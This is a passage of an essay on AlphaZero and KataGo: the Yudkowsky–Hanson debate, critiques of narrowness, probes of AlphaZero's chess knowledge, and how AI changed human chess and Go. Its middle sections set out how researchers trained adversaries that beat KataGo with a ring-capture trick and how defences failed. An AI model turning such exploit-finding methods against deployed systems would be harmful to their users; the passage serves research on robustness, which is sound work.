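In 2017 Yudkowsky described the evidence that would have fitted Hanson's view: slow progress, specific to one domain and dependent on contributions from a large market. He did not say what later result would count against his own view. He thought his opponents now had to assume that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn even for an AI that thinks extremely fast, and he asked people to look out for evidence that this was false. Such evidence is useful to watch for, but so is evidence that the assumption is true. If AI had gone on learning quickly only in games and simulations, this would have been evidence for Hanson's view.

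Events over the next few years partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented under Yudkowsky's post that one could say much the same about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. A very simple design with a great deal of computing power had beaten all sorts of more specialized programs. That is close to the result that should have surprised Hanson, and his estimate of centuries looks much too long in December 2026. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which did without human knowledge, the language models that came closer to general intelligence became broad by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

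*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* covers roughly the first fifteen years after the debate began. The reviewer credits Yudkowsky with predicting better than Hanson that AI would arrive before computer simulations of whole human brains, and with dismissing Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson had thought promising. The reviewer sides with Hanson on whether AI projects would converge on similar designs and benefit from one another's improvements, and on the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008.

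The reviewer judged that Hanson had probably done a little better overall. But these were side predictions, and being right about Cyc or desktop computers doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

### Marcus on what DeepMind built in

Kissinger and his co-authors drew conclusions from board games about reason, as Yudkowsky did about how intelligence grows. Both had to assume that results in a game are evidence about abilities outside it. The psychologist Gary Marcus gave reasons to doubt this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

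DeepMind had written that AlphaGo Zero started "*tabula rasa*", as a blank slate. Marcus thought this was overstated. He described cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero, *a* would be minimal, and everything else would be learned from experience. But DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board and convolution, which lets a network recognize the same pattern wherever it appears. They had also used their knowledge of the games to decide to use rotated and reflected positions for Go but not for chess.

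Built-in machinery doesn't by itself make a system less intelligent. Marcus argued that humans are born with a lot of it too, including some ability to keep track of objects. But AlphaZero's machinery is much more specific, down to the size of the board. People aren't born knowing the size of a Go board, so someone who learns the game can also play on a larger board, try to lose, or say whether there are more black stones than white. AlphaZero could do none of this without retraining, and it had no way to answer questions.

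Marcus concluded that AlphaZero's methods might well be enough for superhuman play in games with two opposed players, no chance and no hidden information. He saw no particular reason to expect them to work elsewhere, such as in Diplomacy, which requires players to form alliances, or charades, which requires acting.

Later programs addressed part of this. MuZero's method also worked for Atari games, though it still included a tree search. Lyre took a position in between, calling AlphaZero's abilities "potentially generalizable" because the same basic design could learn several games. But he thought it was still a long way from general intelligence, since people had to specify its goal.

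### Chollet on skill and practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the objection more general. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, rather than as skill itself. Developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or providing unlimited training data. Skill gained in this way is weak evidence of how well the system would cope with something new.

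Suppose a girl reaches a chess rating of 1500 after 500 games, and a program reaches the same rating after 500,000. On Chollet's definition, if they started with similar knowledge, the girl is much more intelligent, because she gained the same skill from a thousandth of the practice. To test this kind of ability, he proposed abstract puzzles that rely only on basic knowledge close to what humans are born with.

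Chollet's account also explains why skill at chess indicated wider abilities in Kasparov but not in Deep Blue, because only Kasparov had needed general intelligence to acquire it. He thinks people who complain that critics keep changing the standard confuse the program with the process that created it. Much of the intelligence belonged to the researchers, so AlphaZero's victory was partly a human achievement.

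AlphaZero does badly on Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is one of several possible, and also on one he quotes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They summarized some seventy definitions as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and three board games are not a wide range.

Chollet's distinction is important for one kind of status, human distinctiveness, since the ability to learn new things quickly is a good candidate for what sets humans apart. It is less reassuring about another kind, control. A program that needed ten million simulated negotiations to become an unbeatable negotiator would have learned very inefficiently, but people would still lose to it.

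### How human AlphaZero's chess was

AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that it made human knowledge worthless. Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero appeared to confirm his earlier statement that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". In chess, however, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero played all twelve human openings frequently in training.

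Allyn-Feuer and Sanders emphasised that human players and AlphaZero arrived at many of the same openings from opposite directions. Centuries ago, human players strongly preferred to open by moving the king's pawn two squares, and they gradually explored other first moves. AlphaZero started by giving all first moves equal weight and then narrowed them down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that AlphaZero does what good human players do, such as controlling the centre and protecting the king, but more effectively and consistently.

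This agreement is a point in favour of human reason, because centuries of human analysis had got a lot right. But the opening may be where agreement is most likely. White has only twenty legal first moves, several of them plainly poor, and people have studied the good ones more than any other moves in chess. Players who agree about the opening can still differ greatly in strength later in the game.

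Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't deny that difference. They would have bet their life savings that AlphaZero could win a hundred games against all the world's grandmasters together before the grandmasters won one, even if the humans had a day for each move. Their point was that superhuman skill has limits. They put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, and estimated that playing without its queen would reduce its strength to around 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then be 1000 points ahead, which gives an expected score of

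1 / (1 + 10^(−1000/400)) ≈ 99.7%

They offered no games to support this, and the figure is doubtful. We can't reliably infer the effect of losing a queen against a much weaker opponent from the effect of losing one pawn against an equal one. The general idea is still right, since some disadvantage must be too large for any skill to overcome.

They summed up the lesson as "Intelligence is not omnipotence". That is a good reply to anyone who imagines that a superintelligence could do anything, but it doesn't show that humans would stay in control. A machine would not need to be omnipotent to take control from humans, just as humans don't need to be omnipotent to decide what happens to gorillas.

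### What "superhuman" leaves out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objected to the word "superhuman". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, defined superhuman AI on his website as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked him how a system without empathy, conscious self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio asked in return whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

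This did not really answer Vallor, who had asked about the machines that existed then. Bengio's question bears on what machines might do one day. Even if the brain is a machine, the AI systems of 2023 could still have lacked much of what it does.

She argued that "superhuman" means "human, but more so". Superman is superhuman because he has human qualities, including love, grief and doubt, to a greater degree. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for running faster than people. If beating humans at a task were enough, Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War, would already have been superhuman. Requiring a machine to beat humans at more tasks would help only if being human consisted of completing tasks. She gave playing with one's child as an example of intelligent behaviour that has no most efficient solution.

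Vallor's argument is strongest against the premise that human status rests on being the most intelligent, if "intelligent" means getting the most tasks done. It does little to show that machines won't surpass humans at those tasks. AlphaZero's chess is still superhuman in the modest sense of being better than the best human's, and saying so doesn't imply that AlphaZero is a better human in any way. Whether we use the word "superhuman" also doesn't affect the danger of losing control of AI. Vallor agreed with Bengio that powerful, unreliable AI in defence and critical infrastructure was dangerous and needed better governance.

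### Whether the objection applies to newer systems

The objection from narrowness is correct about AlphaZero, and it seriously weakens both conclusions that people drew from the program. Repeating it about the leading models of December 2026 without checking would be a mistake, because they write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject. Marcus could say that AlphaZero was limited to one version of one game, but a general model can at least attempt his questions about the Go board and read the rules of an unfamiliar game.

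Chollet's point about practice is harder to dismiss, because developers train general models on vast amounts of text, and a high exam score may partly reflect thousands of similar exams in that text. Practice explains less when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before.

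## 2021–2026: What such programs know and where they fail

The claim that AI perceives what humans cannot is easier to check in chess than in most fields, because researchers can search AlphaZero's network for human ideas. They found many. Finding none would have been some evidence that its understanding of the game is closed to people. Other researchers looked for situations in which programs of this kind play badly, and found some that a human amateur handles easily.

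### Reading chess ideas from a network

AlphaZero's network processes a position in twenty blocks of calculation. Each block produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. Nobody decided what any of these numbers should stand for. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, by researchers from DeepMind and Google with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tests whether the numbers represent ideas that chess players would recognize.

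They used a probe, a deliberately simple formula that estimates a concept from the activations of one block:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. One of the concepts was king safety, for which Stockfish 8 contains a handwritten formula. The researchers calculated its value in 100,000 positions from human games and chose weights that brought the probe's estimates close to these values, while keeping most weights at zero. Then they tested the probe on 30,000 new positions. A more elaborate probe might have learned to calculate king safety by itself, but a simple one can succeed only if the network has already done most of the calculation.

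The researchers scored each probe against the lazy method of always guessing the average:

r² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors of guessing the average)

Suppose the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the probe estimates 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Guessing the average, 2, every time would give a total of 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect probe.

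After AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, probes halfway through its network predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether a player could capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. The network had therefore learned to look at least one move ahead without help from the search. Many concepts were much easier to read from the activations than from the raw position, so the network was computing them and not just passing on the board position.

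Some probes failed, especially those for concepts about pawns. The probes themselves may be the reason, because there are many pawns on the board and a formula with few non-zero weights can't account for them all. Some of the errors made sense. The researchers examined the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score. In all twelve that the probe rated too highly for White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search plays the exchange out.

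Kramnik's observations in the study are further evidence that people can follow what AlphaZero learns. Before he saw any of the measurements, he looked at random samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version from step 16,000 judged the value of the pieces only crudely, while the version from step 32,000 judged it well. He thought later versions improved mainly at judging attacks on the king. The measurements also showed that AlphaZero learned about material first and king safety later.

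A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, since the probe may have detected something that tends to accompany the concept. A more basic limit is that probes can find only concepts that somebody has thought to look for, so no number of successes would show that AlphaZero knows nothing else. The researchers also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using human labels. They could interpret some of these, such as a count of how many enemy pieces can reach each square, but most of those in the later blocks remained unexplained.

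### The same openings by a different route

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* also measured how human players gradually widened their choice of first moves while AlphaZero narrowed its own. It gave the variety in bits, converted here into a number of equally popular moves. That number was about 1.3 in recorded games from before 1800 and about 3.7 among top players by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's network started at 20, the number of legal first moves, and finished between about 7 and 8. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the database used has only 135 games from before 1800, and AlphaZero's training deliberately adds some randomness to its choices.

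In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, Black can attack White's bishop with a pawn or play the Berlin defence, which brings out a knight. People long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik made it fashionable at the highest level. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting numbers. After training, two of the networks favoured the Berlin, with probabilities of 93% and 89%, and the other two favoured the pawn move almost as strongly.

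Results from the last two networks suggest that the choice was partly luck and that the two replies are about equally good. If the study had trained only one of the first two networks, people might have said that AlphaZero immediately found what humans had missed for centuries.

### Looking for ideas that human games lack

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint later published in the journal PNAS, looked instead for ideas that AlphaZero has and people don't, in order to teach them to people.

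They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something that the program learned late. In each position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects several others. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the choice. They looked for a set of weights, again mostly zero, that gave the activations a higher weighted total along the chosen line than along the rejected lines at every step. These weights represent the concept, much as in a probe, but no human has defined it.

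This method produces a great many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that fit only one position. The researchers therefore filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether a candidate concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less on the concept. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, but many of these were probably not useful ideas in the first place, so the figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

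The second filter was for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and compared the activations they produced in the network. In the last shared block, the activations from AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent ways and those from the human positions in 7,857, although the two sets were about equally varied as raw input. A concept passed if the researchers could reconstruct it more accurately from the first set of activations than from the second. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

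"Novel" here means poorly represented in a sample of human games. A grandmaster might know such an idea well but rarely have a use for it. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it. Players have long used that trick, as the preprint acknowledges. The unusual part comes later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and then continues developing the other pieces. The sacrifice works only because the provoked pawn move has weakened Black's king. A grandmaster who saw this position moved the bishop directly to its final square, and later called AlphaZero's detour "clever".

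### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

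| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but they were tested on few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with twelve puzzles before and twelve after for each of the first three, and sixteen before and sixteen after for the fourth, who would then have improved by only one puzzle. Together, they would have gone from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Luck alone would rarely produce such a gain if the puzzles were unrelated and equally hard, but they were grouped by theme and varied in difficulty.

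The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers had compared their AI students with others trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may come from getting used to the task, or from noticing that the expected answer was usually surprising. A group that studied ordinary puzzles between the two tests would have helped to show whether it did.

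The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they learned something, because they could often explain why AlphaZero's plan worked. One grandmaster who had solved none of the four puzzles on a concept then solved two of the four new ones. But the grandmasters sometimes failed to learn. Another found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept, thinking that Black could keep the extra pawn. Several times, a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move in the comments and then played a different one.

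So four of the best players in the world seem able to learn at least some of AlphaZero's unusual knowledge. It is unclear whether an ordinary club player could. Even the grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles after the lesson. More time might have helped, and the preprint suggests letting players try their own moves against the program to see how it replies.

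Teaching also can't give people AlphaZero's computing power or its stamina. Grandmasters who are ahead tend to simplify the position to win quickly and safely, while AlphaZero's training doesn't reward faster wins. A slow plan that is best for AlphaZero may therefore be a poor choice for someone in the fifth hour of a game, even if that person understands it completely.

### Beating a superhuman program without playing well

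Around the same time, researchers found that programs like AlphaZero could lose through mistakes that a club player would normally avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win, and it learned only from its own moves. During its search it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

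The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Once KataGo had a simple rule about when it could pass, the adversary lost all of a thousand games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, too late to save the stones.

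Looking further ahead helped KataGo surprisingly little. At 4,096 search trials per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million trials per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this circle, because each player in it would need a higher rating than the next. Ratings predict results well only among opponents who are all trying to play good Go.

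Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would hardly ever lose to anyone. Others have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

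AlphaZero's method is probably vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues describe another team's attack on a private replica of AlphaZero. The replica lost 65% of its games when it ran 800 trials per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that it played at least as well as a top-200 professional. But Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the same attack might do worse against a chess program.

### Three attempts at a repair

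KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would withstand new attacks.

Another defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, a version of KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved program. The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. The team therefore trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

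| Defended program | Search trials per move | Wins for a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks were variations on the ring. The team also found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 trials per move.

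The defences partly worked. The adversary that won 81% of its games after the arms race won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 trials, although a different adversary won 42% even at 65,536. Defending against any fixed attack also took little computing power. But an attack with a slightly different ring beat the program again, and finding one usually took a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defended program.

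The failure of the third defence suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself will rarely face an attempt to trap a ring, so it may never learn to judge rings properly. But this doesn't fully explain why the weakness remained after training on thousands of such traps. Beginners can learn the defence from a short explanation, and the different rings look like much the same problem to a human.

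### A game with a short solution

Nim shows a different kind of weakness, one that needs no hostile opponent. Two players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn a player takes as many as they like from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The complete solution has been in print since 1901. To apply it, write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. Here are heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

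| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If any column has an odd count, the player to move can win by making all the counts even. Here the twos column is odd, so the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. Any move the opponent makes will then make some column odd again.

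In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It played well with a few heaps but could not master boards with ten or more, although they would have expected such a method to handle more than fifty. On large boards, its network was no better than chance at identifying which player was winning.

Nim is difficult for such programs because the winner depends on whether counts are odd or even. If one corner of a chessboard is covered, a player who is a queen ahead on the rest of the board is probably still winning, but if one heap in Nim is covered, the visible heaps may give no clue about who is winning. A network that has learned most of chess is therefore useful, while one that has learned most of the rule for Nim may be worthless. Self-play depends on partial knowledge being useful, because the network's rough guesses have to guide the search to better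 moves from which it can learn.

Mistakes in the training games make this worse. A player in a winning position may lose through a later blunder, and the program learns from the wrong result. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) examines how these misleading rewards affect a network's ability to learn odd and even. According to Zhou and Riis, even a modest share of wrong results can reduce a network to guessing.

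They also distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, while an *expert* finds the best move in every position that could arise. On a Nim board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, the first player wins by removing the heap of two. After that, the players can only take single counters until the board is empty. A program can become champion of this board by memorizing that one move, without learning anything about odd and even numbers.

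Chess programs are not experts in this sense either. Leela Chess Zero once missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. A conventional alpha-beta search would have found it almost at once. In most chess positions Leela's own search makes up for its network's mistakes, so it seldom loses a game because of such failures.

The Nim result applies to one way of training, not to machines in general, since a few lines of ordinary code play Nim perfectly. Most people would not discover the rule either, however many games they played. But one person worked it out, and now anyone can learn it in a few minutes, whereas AlphaZero's method includes no way to give the program the rule directly.

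### Whether blind spots cancel superiority

Humans have blind spots too. Kasparov resigned a game he could have drawn against Deep Blue, and nobody concluded that he was a weak player. The contest with KataGo was also unfair in one respect, because the adversary could play any number of games against an opponent that did not learn from its losses. A human champion who had lost a ring of stones twice would watch for it to happen again. If someone could copy a champion, wipe the copy's memory after each game and experiment for months, they might well find an equally embarrassing weakness. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and nobody is known to have exploited its weakness before the researchers did.

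This reply is right about ordinary play. KataGo beats any human who simply tries to play good Go, despite its rare mistakes. These programs are superhuman in the sense that they get better results against normal opposition, but not in the sense that they play at least as well as a human in every position.

The reply works less well against the later experiments. People usually correct a blind spot once someone points it out, whereas KataGo was still losing to new rings after more than a year of training on them. Rings are also rare only in normal games, since an opponent who knows the trick will create one in every game. Such a weakness matters much more in a program that guards a bank account than in one that plays a board game.

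None of this is much comfort to people who fear losing control to machines. Researchers found the ring attack by using another AI system, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and they could practise on a copy that didn't change. Humans might not have a copy to practise on if a machine were working against them, and the machine might learn from its defeats.

The failures count against the idea that a stronger player must understand everything a weaker one does. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* represents human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles and explores the part that only the machine has. Any amateur can learn how to save a ring of stones, yet this knowledge seems to lie in the part that only people have.

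## 1997–2026: Human players and human self-image after the machines won

Chess players have lived with stronger machines for about twenty years, and Go players for ten. Both games therefore offer evidence of what happens to the worth of human achievement when a machine does the same thing better.

### Chess grew after Deep Blue

Far more people play chess now than when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. If people had valued the game mainly as proof of a superior mind, they should have lost interest after that match. *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026) reports that the website Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and more than 277 million members by November 2026. Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. The number of games is a better sign of interest than membership, which includes people who signed up and never came back.

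Top-level chess is doing well too. Gukesh, one of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles, is now playing Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan for the world championship in Geneva. According to IANS's *Gukesh to face challenger Sindarov in World Chess Championship match at Geneva* (2026), both are 20, which makes this the youngest title match ever, and India, the United States and Cyprus also wanted to host it. In *When machines take over* (2025), the sociologist Anicker describes new tournaments, larger prize funds and a growing online audience. Some of Chess.com's events offer about as much prize money as FIDE's most important ones.

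None of this shows that defeat was harmless. Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and smartphones, and the first two came more than twenty years after Deep Blue's win. Interest might have grown just as much, or more, if humans were still the best players. Someone who took up chess in 2020 also had nothing to lose, since machines had been stronger for years. The people with most to lose were professionals who had built their lives on being the best, and a count of new players doesn't measure how defeat affected them.

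### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee Sedol turned professional at 12 and won 14 major international titles. He stopped playing professionally in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo, and explained why in a Korean newspaper interview, *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력* (연, 2026). He had expected to help develop the game and to inspire others by showing them new directions. Once he had to understand and follow AI instead, being a professional lost its meaning for him. He had learned Go as an art, which in his view has no right answers and should have none. Now players were studying from what amounted to an answer sheet.

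He described himself, laughing, as the first person to lose his job to AI. This wasn't literally true, since he could have kept entering tournaments, as other professionals did, but he had lost the part of the job that involved finding out how Go should be played. An explorer who had hoped to chart unknown coasts might feel much the same on learning that a satellite had photographed them all, because he could still sail, and even race other sailors, but no longer discover anything.

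Lee Se-dol said he would certainly play AlphaGo again, because it was an honour to be the first to face it, though he wished he had prepared better. He has since written books, designed board games and taught at a university. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) reports on his new television series, *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he tries jobs that AI can't yet do, such as washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks.

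One player's account can't show how common this loss is. Players who grew up with strong programs never expected to lead the game's development, so they may not miss that role. But Lee's case shows that a champion can lose something that mattered a great deal to him even when the game keeps its players, audience and prizes.

### Memorized openings and suspected cheating

Another complaint is that engines have made chess duller. Wilkenfeld argued in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that they had increased players' understanding but reduced the game's creativity and mystery. Top grandmasters may prepare the first fifteen moves or more before a game. Judit Polgár, who was ranked eighth in the world in 2005, told him that computer analysis often showed that her creative ideas were not necessarily good. All twelve regular games of the 2018 world championship were drawn, which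 had never happened before.

The figures for draws support the complaint less than one might expect. Wilkenfeld cites an analysis that found draws had become up to three times as common since 1850, but slightly less common since about 1990. Engines only became useful to top players around then, so most of the increase must have another cause, such as generally better play.

Preparation can also make games wilder. Anicker describes grandmasters who choose slightly inferior moves to avoid lines their opponents have memorized. In the sixth game of the 2026 title match, Sindarov tried to surprise Gukesh with a risky opening. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026), Sindarov gave up a rook for a less valuable piece on move 13 and put pressure on Gukesh's king and clock. Gukesh blundered on move 23 and lost two moves later. One sharp game, like one match full of draws, is weak evidence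 for a general conclusion, but it shows that engines haven't removed risk from chess at the highest level.

The work of professional players has clearly changed. They now memorize large amounts of computer analysis that they don't fully understand, and they often make mistakes soon after an opponent departs from it. A commentator on the 2024 title match described a "terrible" gap between computer preparation and a player's own understanding.

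Engines have also made it harder to trust a brilliant game. In 1997 Kasparov suspected that a strong human had secretly helped Deep Blue. Anicker points out that this was plausible because human judgement could still have improved the machine's play. Today people suspect players of getting help from machines. The psychologist Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the chess app on his phone can play at grandmaster level. A strong player who cheats may need only a hint at one or two critical moments.

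In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating in online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating at the board, and nobody has shown that he did. Such suspicions also harm honest players, who can't easily prove that they found a surprising move by themselves.

### Human players improved

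While Lee felt he could no longer contribute to Go, professional play was improving. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because players seem to learn from AI mainly in the earlier part.

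They measured quality with KataGo, the program that later lost to the ring trick. For each human move, they compared the estimated chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The closer the two were, the higher the move's quality score. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the data, and subtracted that move's number from 60. If an earlier game had opened with the same nine moves but none had opened with the same ten, the game scored 50.

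The quality of human Go play improved comparatively little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs. Novelty had been falling, as one would expect as recorded games accumulated, but it jumped at the same time.

The two changes were connected. The table shows the average quality of moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, with ordinary moves before the change set at zero:

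| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before 2016, new moves were usually worse than known ones, but afterwards they were nearly as good. A gain of 0.60 can add up over the thirty decisions each player makes in the first sixty moves.

Memorizing the program's moves can't explain all of the improvement, and players seem to have learned something more general. Shin and colleagues left out the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found a similar improvement in the rest. They also found it in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21, which makes memorizing the right reply practically impossible. Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's line.

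The study compares two periods without a control group, so it can't prove that AI caused the change. But a sudden rise after 66 fairly flat years would be a remarkable coincidence if AI were not the cause. The study also used one program, KataGo, to judge people who had learned from similar programs, so a bias shared by the programs and their students could look like skill. But KataGo beats everyone in ordinary play, so moving towards its judgement is probably a real improvement in most positions.

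An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that observing an AI's reasoning process seems to improve human decisions, which suggests how players learned. This fits Lee's remark about the answer sheet, except that people can also learn well from an answer sheet that shows the working.

The evidence from chess is more mixed. Stafford describes an analysis of 125 years of professional tournaments, in which the share of moves matching Stockfish's rose faster among players born after about 1980. Those players were young enough to learn with strong programs at home. But Anicker mentions a 2024 study in which elite players had become slightly less precise in recent years. He thinks this is probably because they were leaving well-analysed lines to confuse their opponents.

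Go players have not all gained equally from AI, even though they learn from the same programs. In July 2026 Lee said that AI had widened the gap between the top players and the rest because the top players make better use of it, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026).

### A human win with two extra stones

In the same month Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the win an encouraging sign of human capabilities, but its headline did not mention the advantage.

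Shin began the deciding game 18½ points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin won by 11½ points and received 250 million won (roughly $170,000) and a car.

Even so, most observers had expected Shin to win at most one game. The 99% presumably applies only if the player who is ahead goes on to play about as well as the program, which no human does. KataGo had also overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who were given the same handicap, so Shin's win was a real achievement. The result suggests that the best human player, given plenty of time against a machine given very little, is now roughly two stones behind KataGo.

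PC Gamer described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Kellin Pelrine had already won many games against a KataGo bot with the ring trick. Shin, by contrast, won by playing good Go.

羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, describes a disadvantage that the extra stones don't remove. When KataGo starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent is almost certain that KataGo has a good continuation ready, so human players try to avoid fights altogether.

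### Who decides what a good move is

Players have also handed over authority to chess engines. To study this, Anicker collected about 271 hours of commentary (2.2 million words) from eleven world championships and qualifying tournaments between 2013 and 2024. He searched the transcripts for words such as "engine" and "human", then read important passages closely.

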